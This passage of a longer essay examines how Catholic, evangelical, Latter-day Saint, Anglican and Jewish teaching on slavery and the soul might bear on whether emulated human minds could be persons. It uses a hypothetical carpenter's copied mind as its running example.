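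Earlier popes apologised more cautiously. In 1992 John Paul II asked forgiveness for a sin in which "some baptized people" had taken part, which put the blame on individual Christians. Anna Rowlands, a Durham University theologian who helped present the encyclical, told McLellan that Leo XIV treats slavery as a question for the whole Church (*In AI encyclical, Pope Leo moves church's needle on slavery, just war*, 2026). Black Catholic Messenger's *Pope Leo XIV apologizes for Vatican role in slavery* describes Leo's apology as probably the first by a pope to fault the Vatican itself. It adds that in 2023 Pope Francis repudiated the "Doctrine of Discovery", the old justification for European rule over other peoples' lands, without mentioning the enslavement of Africans.

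### Whether the doctrine changed

John Noonan, a legal historian and American federal judge, argued in 2005 that Catholic moral doctrine on slavery had changed. For centuries popes, bishops and approved theologians had taught that a Catholic could own a slave without sin, and now the Church taught that nobody could. He thought Christians had learned through experience, and by imagining themselves in the slave's position, what loving one's neighbour required. He did not think the change came from someone finding a mistake in the old reasoning.

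Defenders of continuity reply that the Church came to understand its own principles better and reversed none of them. Feser argues that for five centuries popes have condemned chattel slavery, in which the owner has complete property rights in a human being. They tolerated servitude as a punishment or to pay off a debt for longer, and in these forms the master's rights were limited. Theologians eventually concluded that these milder forms nearly always turned into chattel slavery in practice, and rejected them too. In Arnold's *Pope Leo XIV builds on teachings of prior pontiffs*, Tom Nash of the organisation Catholic Answers makes the more modest claim that the Church never *definitively* taught that chattel slavery was just. In his view, Nicholas V was making a practical judgment about one place and time, which Catholics are free to criticise.

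The instruction of 1866 is hard to reconcile with Feser's account. It allowed Christians to buy and sell people who would serve for life, without requiring that they owe a debt or have committed a crime. Feser could answer that it gave the owner only their labour and protected their marriages and faith, but a person whom one master can sell to another is very close to being property. Nash's claim is easier to defend, because a reply to one missionary bishop is not a definitive teaching. But accepting it means conceding that Rome would have given the wrong answer to a Catholic who asked in 1866 whether he could buy a slave. Leo XIV writes of the "development" of doctrine and of growth in understanding "perennial truths", which is closer to Feser's and Nash's views than to Noonan's.

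The two views suggest different ways the Church could reach a judgment about emulated minds. If doctrine only develops, a pope could recognize them as persons only by finding that they had always counted as such, as Paul III found that the Indians were true men. The existing condemnation of slavery would then cover them at once. But if the Church had already definitively taught something that ruled this out, perhaps about how a soul is joined to a body, no later pope could set that teaching aside.

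On Noonan's view, Catholics who had worked and prayed beside emulated minds might come to see them as neighbours, and Church teaching could then change, even if that contradicted earlier documents. Change would be possible in more cases, but it would probably be slow, because the experience has to come first. New protections could also be less secure. McGreevy notes that doctrinal development worries theologians because teaching the Church now calls settled might later change.

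Rome's first ruling on emulated minds might well resemble its 1866 ruling on slavery. A bishop would ask whether a parish could hire the carpenter's copy to repair its roof beams, or whether a priest could hear the copy's confession, and the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, as the Holy Office is now called, would reply. The reply could easily set conditions for using such copies before anyone in Rome had decided whether a Catholic could own one. It would guide Catholics for years, though later popes could abandon it. The 1866 answer to Massaia stood for 22 years before Leo XIII contradicted it, and Leo XIV cites it in a footnote as evidence of how late the Church was to condemn slavery.

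## The view that an emulated mind would not be a person

The Dicastery could also tell the bishop that the carpenter's copy is a machine, and that hiring it to repair a roof is no more slavery than renting a crane. Recent Catholic documents point towards this answer, though they were written mostly with AI in mind. Southern ministers such as Furman and Thornwell could not defend slavery this way, because their own doctrine required them to believe that slaves had souls. No Christian doctrine requires a minister to believe that an emulated mind has a soul, so he could deny that it had one without giving up any of his beliefs.

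### The Catholic argument

The argument starts from the claim that a human being is a single thing, both material and spiritual. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial intelligence that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, makes this claim, in line with Aquinas's view of the soul as the form of the body. It rejects the idea that the soul is a part stored inside the body and the body is a shell around it.

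Catholic teaching holds that God creates each soul directly, so neither parents nor engineers can supply one. The International Theological Commission, a panel of theologians who advise the Vatican, published *Quo vadis, humanitas?* in March 2026 with Leo XIV's approval. The document repeats Pope Francis's view that a personal being can appear in the material world only through "a direct action of God".

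For Aristotle and Aquinas, the soul is the form of a living thing, meaning what makes it alive. A brain scan records how cells are arranged and connected, but a copy of that structure need not be alive, so copying it would not necessarily copy the soul. Aristotle said that a hand carved in stone is a hand in name only, because it cannot do what hands do. A defender of emulated minds could use the same example to argue the opposite, since the copy would do much of what a brain does.

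Aristotle's example of a bed fits the Catholic argument better. He wrote that if somebody buried a bed and the rotting wood sprouted, it would grow into more wood, not another bed. The carpenter has imposed a shape on the wood, which keeps its own nature. A Catholic could likewise say that engineers have imposed a pattern on a computer, which could later run a different program. On this view, the copy does not feed itself, grow or heal, so there is no living body for a soul to be the form of, and the copy is an artefact that people may own.

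The fact that a company made the copy does not by itself show that it lacks a soul. The Church condemns in vitro fertilisation but regards the children born from it as persons. Aquinas held that God creates souls even for children conceived in adultery, because the natural process is good even if the parents' act is not. The argument against the copy therefore rests on its lack of a living human body. It shows that Catholics have no particular reason to expect God to give a soul to anything else, but it does not prove that he never would.

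Aquinas's view that no bodily organ does the understanding creates a more awkward problem. He thought that in this life understanding depends on images from the senses and the brain, but an emulation copies only the brain, so if he was right it should understand nothing. Perhaps, then, no emulation of a human brain will ever work properly, and the carpenter's copy will recite measurements but fail to fit a staircase into an unfamiliar house.

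But suppose the emulation succeeds and behaves just as she would have. Her immaterial intellect would then seem to have made no difference to what she said, since a program that models only the physical activity of her brain can reproduce it. Few followers of Aquinas would accept that. They could reply that engineers adjust the model to match recordings of her living brain, so it might reproduce the effects of her understanding without understanding anything. That is possible, but then an emulation that did understand could not show it by its behaviour.

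The International Theological Commission comes closest to discussing uploading, which it does not name, in a passage on how digital technology changes people's view of themselves. It says there that people may treat self-awareness as information to transfer to media more durable than flesh. In a footnote it also mentions a tradition older than Aquinas's that divides a human being into body, soul and spirit. Catholics who preferred that tradition would probably reach the same conclusion about the copy, since the commission considers the body essential to a person's identity.

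### Leo XIV's reasons, applied to an emulation

Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, told a meeting at the Vatican on 30 October that machines are tools, not persons. He was speaking to AI experts about AI systems, not emulated minds, and Noovo Info's *Les agents d’IA sont «des outils, pas des personnes»* (2026) applied his remark to AI agents. He supported the claim by quoting section 99 of his encyclical, which says that "so-called artificial intelligences" lack bodies and experiences, feel neither pleasure nor suffering, gain no maturity from their dealings with others, and have no inner understanding of responsibility, friendship, work or love.

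Anyone using this list against emulated minds would have to check each item again. First, engineers could attach an emulation to a robot or a simulated body. A Catholic would reply that neither is a living body. This may show that the copy is not a human being, but Catholics also believe in angels, whom Aquinas considered persons although they have no bodies. So something without a body can be a person if God has created it as one.

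It is harder to decide whether an emulation would have experiences. The Vatican objects to the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers from a human's, because the test ignores how the machine produces them. It also points out that AI learns from data that include records of human experience. A chatbot that complains of toothache may therefore be repeating what people write about toothache. If the carpenter's copy complained of toothache, it would do so because its modelled nerve cells were doing what hers did when her tooth hurt. That removes one good reason for ignoring the complaint, but it does not prove that the copy feels pain. Aquinas thought that sensation takes place in living organs, so he would probably have said that the copy feels none.

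In the Catholic view, the copy would not be a person even if it felt real pain. The commission describes animals as sentient beings that deserve care and respect, but warns against treating pets almost as persons. If the copy could suffer, its owner might owe it the same decent treatment as a horse, but he could still sell it.

As for relationships, the copy would remember learning to use a plane and falling out with a sister, and it would have met new colleagues by evening. The commission writes that computers "do not remember; they merely store data", so it would presumably say the copy holds a record of someone else's childhood. But newborn babies have not matured through relationships either, and the Church considers them persons.

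The Vatican would not accept Leo's list as a test of human worth. In its note, the Vatican holds that a person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements and is undiminished in an unborn child or an unconscious patient, so lacking an ability cannot by itself disqualify anyone. To deny that a machine with all these abilities would qualify, a Catholic has to go back to the argument about the soul. Leo's list describes present AI systems and would fit an emulation much less well.

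Leo also argued that granting AI systems rights, or even legal personality, could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". For example, a hospital whose AI agent ordered the wrong dose might blame the agent. Similarly, if the emulated copy in the furniture factory injured a worker and the law held only the copy responsible, the company could delete it and pay nothing.

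But the law does not have to work that way. Employers are already liable for much of the harm their employees do at work, even though those employees are persons. American slave states separated rights from responsibility in the opposite direction, hanging enslaved people for crimes while denying them almost every right. Leo's warning is a good reason to write the law carefully, but it has little bearing on whether the copy is a person in the moral sense.

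### The evangelical version

Evangelicals have reached similar conclusions about AI while relying less on Aristotle. In April 2019 the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, issued a statement of principles on AI. According to Christianity Today (2019), experts in business, technology, ethics and theology wrote its 12 articles, each with affirmations and denials. The Biblical Recorder, a Baptist newspaper, reports that nearly 70 Southern Baptist and other evangelical leaders signed it.

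The signers affirm that God made every human being in his image, with equal worth and moral agency, and "distinct from all creation". They say that no one should assign human identity, worth or moral agency to technology, and that AI will never equal the worth of those who bear God's image. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence* quotes them telling Christians not to fear any technology, because nothing will ever "supplant the image of God" in human beings. In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution asking that human dignity be central to any rules on AI. The ERLC still uses the 2019 statement and reprints it in a later booklet, *The Work of Our Hands*.

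The statement separates human beings from technology. A chatbot is easy to classify as technology, but an emulated mind is both technology and a copy of someone who bears God's image. Evangelicals might say that the image passes only from parents to children, since Genesis 5:3 says that Adam fathered Seth in his own likeness. A critic could answer that the copy resembles the person it was copied from more closely than that person's child would. The 2019 statement was not about uploads, so its signers did not have to choose between these answers. It also does not bind other evangelicals, who have no equivalent of the Catholic magisterium.

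An article from the ERLC does discuss uploading, in response to the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who thinks that people may be able to upload minds sooner than most of us expect. The writer grants that we may one day copy our brains, but insists that "the real you is the embodied you". The writer's main evidence is that Jesus rose from the dead with a body and told Thomas to touch his wounds, and that Christians expect to live with him in bodies of their own.

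This is a good reason for a Christian not to expect eternal life from a scan. If the carpenter had signed up for one in the hope of surviving her death, the ERLC could fairly tell her that the copy would not be her. But the copy may still be a person, even if it is a different person from the carpenter.

### The charge of Gnosticism

The ERLC article also accuses uploading's supporters of reviving Gnosticism. The Gnostics were religious groups, strongest in the second century, many of whom taught that an inferior or hostile power had made the material world and that salvation released a divine spark from it. Other Christians believed that God had made matter good and had taken on flesh himself, so they condemned the Gnostics. In the ERLC's version of the charge, people who hope to upload themselves treat the mind as the real person and the body as hardware that happens to be running it.

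Catholics make the same accusation. The commission applies Pope Francis's term "neo-Gnosticism" to transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, including death. It thinks they resent the human condition, want to free people from the body, community and history, and forget that every human being is first of all somebody's child, who receives life instead of producing it. In his encyclical, Leo XIV treats transhumanism as one of the narratives behind the promises of AI and contrasts it with an "authentic 'more than human'" that comes through God's grace.

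The comparison with the Gnostics is only partly fair. Most people who hope to be uploaded are materialists who expect to need hardware of some kind, whereas Gnostics wanted to escape matter altogether. But both groups regard the body a person is born with as dispensable, which is what bothers the ERLC and the commission.

Even if the charge is fair, it applies to the people who want uploading, not to the resulting minds. Someone might be scanned by force, or agree to a scan for medical research without expecting to survive in it. The Catholic Church similarly considers motive in cremation, which it has allowed since 1963 unless Catholics choose it for reasons contrary to Christian teaching, such as to deny the resurrection. Whether or not a bishop thought the carpenter was wrong to want a copy, he would still have to decide whether the copy was a person.

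### One soul and two copies

Another argument is based on the fact that one scan can produce several copies. If the carpenter's soul went with the scan, it would have to be in both of the copies the company started. By evening, the copy at the factory may have lied to a foreman, while the copy at the builder's told the truth all day. One soul cannot have both told that lie and not told it, so it seems that her soul is in neither copy.

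Starting only one copy would not help the company much. In the 1950s the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man called Charles who wakes up with what seem to be the memories of Guy Fawkes. If this could happen to Charles, it could also happen to his brother Robert, and they could not both be Guy Fawkes. Williams concluded that having the memories would not be enough to make Charles into Fawkes, even if Robert never had them. Likewise, whether a copy has the carpenter's soul should not depend on whether a technician starts a second one.

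This is a strong argument that neither copy is the carpenter, but it does not show that neither is a person. Identical twins are two persons, though they begin as one embryo, which splits within about two weeks of fertilisation. A Catholic who thinks that God gives the embryo a soul at conception has to explain how two persons come from it. Perhaps one twin keeps the first soul and God creates another for the second, or the first embryo dies and God creates two new souls. Norman Ford, a Catholic priest and philosopher, argued in 1988 that no human individual exists until the embryo can no longer split. The Church has not settled when the soul arrives, but it asks everyone to treat the embryo as a person from conception. This rule for doubtful cases might also help emulated minds.

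All of these accounts end with two persons, each with their own soul. God could also give each copy its own soul, and the copies would be more like the carpenter's twin sisters than like the carpenter. Defenders of the Catholic argument can answer that each half of a divided embryo is a living human body, which grows by itself, and that a copied program is not. If they are right, the duplication argument adds little to the case against personhood, because that case still depends on whether a soul needs a living human body.

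Computer copies raise some problems that twins do not. The company could save the factory copy at noon, let it work until midnight and then restart it from the noon file, losing the afternoon and evening. It could also run the same hour twice with the same inputs and get the same thoughts. A church that believed emulated minds had souls would have to say whether somebody had died at midnight, and whether the second run of the hour had a new soul. A cautious bishop might take these problems as a reason to wait before deciding, though they do not prove that the copies have no souls.

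### The carpenter's copies

If this view is right, the carpenter has died. Her parish would hold a funeral, pray for her soul and expect God to raise her on the last day. The copies at the factory and the builder's would be equipment containing a very detailed record of her. No priest could hear their confessions or give them communion, since the sacraments are for living human beings. The commission holds that nobody may treat another person as an object of possession, but this would not protect the copies, so the company could hire them out, pause them or delete them.

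The company would still have some duties. It would be responsible for every bad cut and faulty drawing, because the Vatican holds that human beings must bear ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI. It would also need the carpenter's consent. Since Catholics treat a dead person's body with respect, they might well expect the company to take similar care of a file that holds her private memories.

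The Vatican also says that AI should never be misrepresented as a person, and that doing so for fraud is a grave wrong. If the same rule covered emulated minds, the company could not let the carpenter's daughter believe that she was talking to her mother. But the copy would tell the daughter that it was her mother, and would seem to mean it, so the company would have to edit the copy or order it to say that it was a machine. This is no worse than correcting a misleading label if the copy is an artefact, but if the Catholic argument is wrong and the copy is a person, the company would be forcing her to deny that she was one.

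The commission notes that transhumanist manifestos hardly mention prayer. The carpenter prayed every day, so her copies would too. A priest who accepted the argument that they were not persons would have to tell his parishioners that nobody was praying when the copies said their prayers.

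## The view that an emulated mind could be a person

That priest would have to be sure that God had not given the copies souls. When the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked whether computers could think, he considered the objection that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God gives to every man and woman but never to an animal or a machine. Turing argued that such certainty sets a limit on God's power.

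### God's power to give a soul

Turing accepted no part of the objection but answered it in religious terms. He granted that God cannot make one equal to two, but thought God must be free to give a soul to an elephant. God would probably do so only if a mutation also gave the elephant a better brain for the soul to use. Turing thought the same argument worked for machines and was merely harder to "swallow". He argued that engineers would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do, because both only provide "mansions for the souls that He creates".

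If God gave souls to emulations, as Catholics believe he does to children, the company that started the carpenter's copies would have made two places for souls to live, but could hardly claim to own the souls. The argument also suits her copies better than it suited the computers of 1950, because the elephant in Turing's example needed an improved brain before it could receive a soul, and the copies already run on a model of a brain that, in the Christian view, belonged to someone with a soul.

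But God's ability to give a machine a soul is poor evidence that he has done so. He could presumably give one to a crane, yet people don't treat cranes as if they had souls. Turing seems to have seen this, because he reduced the disagreement to whether God would consider the circumstances suitable. A follower of Aquinas could also use Turing's concession that God cannot make one equal to two. If a human soul is by definition the form of a living human body, then a computer with a human soul is a contradiction, which not even God can bring about. God could still make the copy another kind of person, as Catholics believe he did with the angels.

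In *God, souls, and Turing*, the cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord (2010) argues that the theological objection is stronger than Turing and most later readers have thought. Turing called his reply to it "mere speculation" and was not much impressed by theological arguments for anything. He recalled that people had quoted the book of Joshua, in which the sun stands still, to refute Copernicus. Astronomers could settle that dispute by observation, but nobody has suggested an observation that would reveal a soul.

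### The soul as a pattern

John Polkinghorne, a Cambridge physicist who became an Anglican priest, thought that the soul is the pattern in which the body's atoms are organised, so God does not need to give it separately. *Interview with John Polkinghorne* (Miles, 2020) records his explanation. The atoms in a human body change all the time, so they cannot be what makes an old woman the same person she was as a girl, but the pattern lasts. Mladin quotes his fuller definition, in which the pattern is "almost infinitely complex, dynamic, information-bearing". Polkinghorne told Miles that people who ask when the soul reaches the embryo were missing the point, because the soul isn't an extra part that arrives from somewhere else.

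Like the Christian physicalists, Polkinghorne relied on God for life after death. He compared the pattern to a great picture, which is lost for good if somebody burns it. But he believed that God remembers each person's pattern and will give it a body again at the resurrection. Closer to Truth's *Polkinghorne's Dual-Aspect Monism* adds that until then the dead person is not aware of anything.

Supporters of uploading can sound much like Polkinghorne. In a passage that Mladin quotes, the roboticist Hans Moravec defines a human being as "the pattern and the process" in the head and body, and calls the rest "mere jelly". Moravec hoped a computer would preserve the pattern, while Polkinghorne trusted God to do it. But if the soul is a pattern, it isn't obvious why only God could preserve a copy of it.

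One reason might be that a brain scan records too little. Polkinghorne meant the pattern of the whole body, and Mladin thinks even that would not be enough. He argues that people are so entangled with one another and with the rest of nature that uploading one person would require uploading the entire cosmos, which only God could do. This standard seems too strict. The carpenter was still herself after she moved to another town, and she would still have been herself after a heart transplant. So a person's pattern can lose a good deal and still be hers, though nobody knows how much.

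The theologian Noreen Herzfeld objects to the idea that the self is information. According to CTNS's *J.K. Russell Research Conference with Noreen Herzfeld, More than Information*, she regards it as a new version of Descartes's dualism, which places the self wholly in the mind. Burdett and Leung similarly complain that transhumanists treat the world of information as a supernatural realm opposed to the natural one. These complaints are fair to make about anyone who expects to live as pure data, but they apply less well to Polkinghorne, who told Miles that human beings must have a body of some kind to survive as themselves.

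It is harder to say whether a computer that runs the pattern would embody it or only describe it. The philosopher John Searle, who was not religious, pointed out that a computer model of digestion does not digest anything, and he thought that a computer model of consciousness would likewise not be conscious. A Christian physicalist could agree with him and hold that only living brains think. Another could follow Lynne Rudder Baker, a Christian philosopher who held that a person is a being with a first-person perspective, meaning the ability to think of oneself as oneself. She believed that such a being needs a body, but not necessarily a biological one. Neither physicalist could use the main Catholic argument against the copies, since neither believes that God gives anyone a soul.

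Suppose Polkinghorne was right that the soul is a pattern, and that the emulation is accurate enough to reproduce it. When the carpenter's two copies start, both have her pattern, since a pattern can be in two places at once. This greatly weakens the duplication argument, which depends on a soul being in only one place. By evening the two patterns differ from each other and from the one she had when she died, which God still remembers. At the resurrection God could give bodies to all three, and they would be three people. The pattern view therefore gives more support to calling the copies persons than to calling either one the carpenter.

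*‘Through Valley of the Shadow of Death’* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by drawing on Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who saw death as a necessary stage in the transformation of the universe. It argues that uploading could not spare anyone from dying, and that an uploaded mind would have passed through a real death into a new form of life. On that account, the carpenter's parish would be right to hold her funeral even if it then welcomed her copies.

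### Latter-day Saints and the material spirit

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints rejects the assumption, shared by Descartes and Aquinas, that spirit is immaterial. Joseph Smith, who founded the Church in 1830, taught that spirit is a finer kind of matter and that God the Father has a body as solid as a human being's. Lincoln Cannon argues in *Mormon Bodies and Mind Uploading* (2015) that these beliefs are compatible with uploading. He is a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association and does not speak for the Church's leaders.

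Cannon argues from the Latter-day Saint understanding of human life. In this view, each person lived before birth as a spirit, with a body made of spirit, and entered a mortal body at birth. The person leaves that body at death and receives an immortal one at the resurrection. Cannon concludes that minds cannot depend on any particular material, because they have already moved from one kind of body to another and will do so again.

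Cannon insists that an uploaded mind would still need a body, though it could be an emulated one. Software can move from one computer to another, but it always needs some hardware to run on. Latter-day Saint scripture also calls the separation of spirit and body "bondage". Cannon even finds a precedent for emulated bodies in Smith's remark that resurrected bodies will have spirit instead of blood. He suggests that emulated blood might reasonably be called "spirit" compared with real blood. This reading is ingenious but stretches the text, since Smith was describing what God would do with people who rise from their graves.

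Smith's materialism may also count against the copies. He said that only purer eyes than ours can see spirit, so an electron microscope would presumably miss it. A brain scan would then record the carpenter's nerve cells but not her spirit, which would have gone to wait for the resurrection. The copies might have new spirits or none at all. Cannon cites a passage in which God cannot create intelligence but can place it, which leaves some room for new spirits. He prefers to read such passages as hints that mind is itself a kind of information, though other Latter-day Saints are free to read them differently. If he is right, the scan may not have left anything out.

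Anyone who did follow Cannon would object in practice to how the company treats the copies. The factory copy controls machines and so has something like hands, but the one that checks drawings may have little or no body. This tradition regards lacking a body as a deprivation, so a Latter-day Saint who considered the copy a person would probably expect the company to give it a body, at least a simulated one.

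### The image of God as a relationship

Some theologians think it matters less what a creature is made of than who speaks to it. The twentieth-century Protestant theologian Karl Barth held that the image of God lies in a relationship, in which God addresses human beings as "you", they can answer, and they are made to live face to face with one another in the same way. Barth applied this only to human beings, but Anne Foerst, a German theologian who worked among robot builders at MIT in the 1990s, argued that people become persons because God and other people accept them, and that a community might one day accept a robot too. *Mind Uploading and Embodied Cognition* (Lorrimar, 2019) cites Karen O'Donnell's argument that bearing God's image is something one does, and that an AI might learn to do it. Foerst and O'Donnell were discussing robots and AI systems, but an emulated mind would start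 with an advantage over these, since it would already remember a lifetime of dealings with God and other people.

In Luke's Gospel a lawyer asks Jesus who counts as his neighbour. Jesus tells him about a Samaritan who helped a wounded stranger, then asks which character acted as a neighbour. A preacher could use the story to tell a congregation to stop trying to classify the carpenter's copies. The congregation could greet them, pray with them, forgive them and expect them to visit the sick in return.

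Mladin gives two reasons to be wary of this. He writes that people see persons everywhere, including in dolls, clouds and pets, so a warm relationship may show only that the human in it is lonely. He also thinks a simulation cannot love anyone, because loving somebody means turning up in person and doing things for them. The first warning is sound, and it applies to today's chatbots as well as to emulations. The second was about simulations of the dead, and it might not apply to a copy with a robot body. If the carpenter's daughter were in hospital, such a copy could sit by her bed all night.

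Relational accounts also face the opposite problem. If being treated as somebody makes one a person, an owner could keep the copies from ever becoming persons by not letting them talk to anyone. Yet slaveholders did not make people any less human by refusing to treat them as neighbours. Theologians usually avoid making personhood depend on human treatment by saying that God's call comes first and that human beings only respond to it. The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters, for example, thinks that God confers dignity on people, who then claim it for themselves, as Calvin Mercer reports in Peters's *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin Mercer* (2026). But then a congregation cannot tell from its own friendship with a copy whether God has called the copy. The relational view gives no reason to exclude the copies for what they are made of, but it provides no test for including them.

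### Mercer's case for inclusion

Calvin Mercer, a professor of religion at East Carolina University, has probably been more open to emulated minds than most Christian scholars. *A Theological Embrace of Transhuman and Posthuman Beings* (Mercer, 2020) lists emulated minds, cyborgs and superintelligent machines among the new kinds of being that Christians may have to assess.

Mercer's main precedent is a first-century dispute over whether Gentile converts to Christianity had to be circumcised. Some early Christians held that they did, because God's covenant with Abraham required it. Paul had grown up in this tradition, but he came to believe that God accepts Jews and Gentiles alike through faith, without any change to their bodies. Paul won, and the church admitted Gentiles on terms that many of its members had thought impossible. Mercer infers that Christianity is flexible enough to do something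 similar again.

Mercer then argues that uploads could be God's creatures even though engineers made them. He borrows the theologian Philip Hefner's idea that humans are "created co-creators". God made people able to make things, so he may go on creating through their work. Mercer also compares uploads with intelligent aliens. Pope Francis said in 2014 that he would baptise Martians if they asked, and Paul Tillich, a German-American theologian, thought that God might have become incarnate on other worlds too.

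Mercer admits that the comparison with the Gentiles is imperfect, since nobody doubted that Gentiles were human. Dropping a rule about what people should do to their bodies, as Paul did, is also very different from saying that they don't need bodies. The quarrel does show that Christians have given up a bodily requirement that scripture seemed to impose, but they did so for people who could already believe and repent. Whether uploads can believe and repent is part of the dispute.

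He leaves theologians to decide whether such beings have free will, whether they are fallen, as Christians believe human beings are, and, if so, how Christ's incarnation would save them. The first two questions look easier to answer for the carpenter's copies than for a superintelligent machine. A faithful copy would have her temper and remember the lies she regretted, so if she was free and sinful, the copy probably would be too. The third question is harder because many Christians believe that Christ saved human beings by becoming one of them, and they would have to decide whether a copy is human enough to be included.

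Writing for Peters in 2026, Mercer bases dignity on a being's value before God, not on its intelligence. He warns that Christian theology "should not be too quick to deny to posthumans their personhood". He claims only that welcoming such beings is a legitimate Christian position, not that Christianity requires it.

### Lorrimar on minds and bodies

Victoria Lorrimar, a theologian in Brisbane, starts from research on *embodied cognition*, the idea that thinking depends on the rest of the body as well as the brain. Some of her evidence comes from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who found that ordinary speech is full of metaphors drawn from bodily experience. People speak of a warm welcome because affection often comes with physical warmth, and say that prices rise because filling a glass raises the level. Lorrimar concludes that any mind a computer might have could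 not really be a human one, "because human minds come in human bodies".

Lorrimar still says that theology does not forbid uploading and that a proper Christian account of humanity will not necessarily exclude the copies. Paul promised that the dead would rise with imperishable bodies, which would also differ drastically from the ones people have now. She wants theologians to work out how uploading would alter worship and belief instead of protesting that it is incompatible with their religion.

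Lorrimar's two conclusions are compatible if the first is about how a mind works and the second is about who belongs. She suggests that an uploaded mind would at first remember its old body and keep its metaphors, much as people who lose their hearing late in life tend to keep their way of speaking. Later it might change. The carpenter knew oak from pine by its weight and smell, but after ten years of checking drawings, the copy at the builder's might think about wood in a way that no living carpenter would understand. It might also lose its feeling for kneeling, or for stories, which Lorrimar thinks people understand partly through their bodies. These changes could make it a stranger in the parish, but being a stranger would not stop it from being a person. The evidence that bodies shape thought also does not show that a simulated body would prevent it from having a mind.

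Early Christians might have found an emulated mind's lack of appetite less troubling than modern ones do. Edwards (2025), in *The Fathers, Computers and Us*, argues that early Christians valued bodily needs and strong emotions less than present-day critics of AI do. Evagrius, a fourth-century monk, taught that Christians must free themselves from the passions before they can love properly, and Gregory of Nyssa thought that only the inner self bore God's image. But Edwards also stresses that the early church believed firmly, even literally, in the resurrection of the body, so its teaching would offer little support to anyone who wanted to leave bodies behind. *From San Junipero to Eternity?* notes that even the Christian Transhumanist Association, which favours human enhancement, does not want a future without bodies.

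### The rule for doubtful cases

A bishop who found these arguments plausible but inconclusive might still have to tell a Catholic factory owner whether to delete a copy. Catholic teaching has a rule for a similar doubt, about when an embryo receives a soul. In section 60 of *Evangelium Vitae*, his 1995 encyclical on the value of human life, John Paul II held that the "mere probability" that a human person is involved is enough to forbid killing an embryo.

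Moral theologians often explain this kind of reasoning with the example of a hunter who sees something move in the bushes and can't tell whether it is a deer or a man. He must not shoot until he knows, because by waiting he risks only missing a deer, whereas by shooting he might kill a man, and his uncertainty would not excuse him.

The same reasoning could apply to the carpenter's copies. If a copy is probably a person, deleting it would probably kill someone, and the company would save only some storage and electricity, so it must not delete the copy. This is an inference from John Paul II's reasoning, not something he taught, and he was not writing about machines. Mercer's warning against denying personhood too quickly supports the same conclusion, but it is advice to theologians, not a prohibition.

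A Catholic could object that John Paul's rule assumes a living human organism. John Paul argued that a new human life begins at fertilisation and asked how a human individual could fail to be a human person. The remaining doubt was whether that individual had a soul yet, whereas the doubt about an emulation is whether it is the kind of thing that could ever have one. An embryo also grows into an adult if nobody interferes, while the carpenter's copy will never become anything Catholics already recognise as a person.

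This objection shows that section 60 does not already cover emulated minds. It is weaker against the reasoning behind the rule, because the hunter is also unsure what kind of thing is in front of him. The Church has even addressed this sort of doubt in its liturgy. If a baby was born so deformed that a priest could not tell whether it was human, the Roman Ritual of 1614, a book of services for priests, instructed him to baptise it with the words "If you are a human being, I baptise you."

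But the hunter knows that men sometimes walk in the woods, and the baby had a human mother, whereas nobody knows whether any program has ever been a person. If a bare possibility were enough, Catholics could not safely delete a chatbot or throw away a doll, so the rule should apply only when there is some positive reason to think that a person may be there. A physicalist, or anyone who accepted Polkinghorne's view of the soul, could find such a reason in the working model of the carpenter's brain. A bishop who believed that only a living human body can have a human soul might put the probability close to zero, and then the rule would forbid nothing.

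John Paul's rule is also limited to killing. To protect the copies from sale, a bishop might borrow the demand for moral certainty from the Holy Office's 1866 answer on buying slaves. A buyer who had to be morally certain that a copy was not a person could hardly buy one. But the 1866 answer allowed some sales of people, so a company could also quote it to defend selling copies.

A ban on deletion would also not require the company to keep the copies running. The company could save both copies to a disk, store the disk for a few dollars a year, and never start them again. The copies would then be in a similar position to the thousands of abandoned embryos in clinic freezers, which the Vatican described in 2008 as an injustice that nobody could resolve.

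## Judaism, Islam, Buddhism and Hinduism on slavery and made minds

Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi, who died in 1718, asked whether a living man made by mystical means could count towards a minyan, the ten Jews needed for public prayer. His family believed that an ancestor, Rabbi Elijah of Chelm, had made such a man. Jewish writers on artificial intelligence still start from Ashkenazi's answer. Muslims, Buddhists and Hindus have to start from less directly related teachings about how a spirit or a stream of consciousness comes to a body. All four religions also have a long history of slaveholding.

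### Jewish slave law and the quarrel of 1861

The Hebrew Bible has separate rules for Israelite and foreign slaves. An Israelite who sold himself because he was poor went free in the seventh year. Foreign slaves served for life, under the verses in Leviticus that southern ministers quoted. The rabbis of the Talmud, the main collection of Jewish law and debate, brought foreign slaves partly into Judaism. Such a slave underwent circumcision, kept many of the commandments, and became a full Jew if his owner freed him. One rabbi taught that freeing him broke the commandment in Leviticus that such slaves serve forever. But in another Talmudic passage, Rabbi Eliezer found fewer than ten men at a synagogue and freed his slave to complete the minyan, the group of ten needed for communal prayer.

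Jewish law also recognised that slaves had minds of their own. An owner had to pay for damage done by his ox but not by his slave, because an angry slave could otherwise burn a neighbour's grain to ruin his master. Grossman (2024), in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, suggests that the same reasoning could excuse the owner of an intelligent machine. He also warns that if nobody has to pay, nobody has a reason to make the machines safe. Under the old rule, the company could own the carpenter's copy at the furniture factory and still refuse to pay a worker injured by that copy.

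On 4 January 1861, as southern states were leaving the Union, Rabbi Morris Raphall preached a sermon in New York, *The Bible View of Slavery*, on whether slaveholding was a sin. He pointed out that the Ten Commandments mention slaves twice, once to give them rest on the Sabbath and once among the property that a neighbour must not covet. He thought it close to blasphemy to call slaveholders sinners when Abraham and Job had owned slaves. Yet he said he was no friend of slavery, and he criticised the South for treating slaves as things. In the Bible, he said, a slave was a person whose dignity others had to respect. He thought this gave slaves some rights, such as going free if their master knocked out a tooth, but still allowed others to own them.

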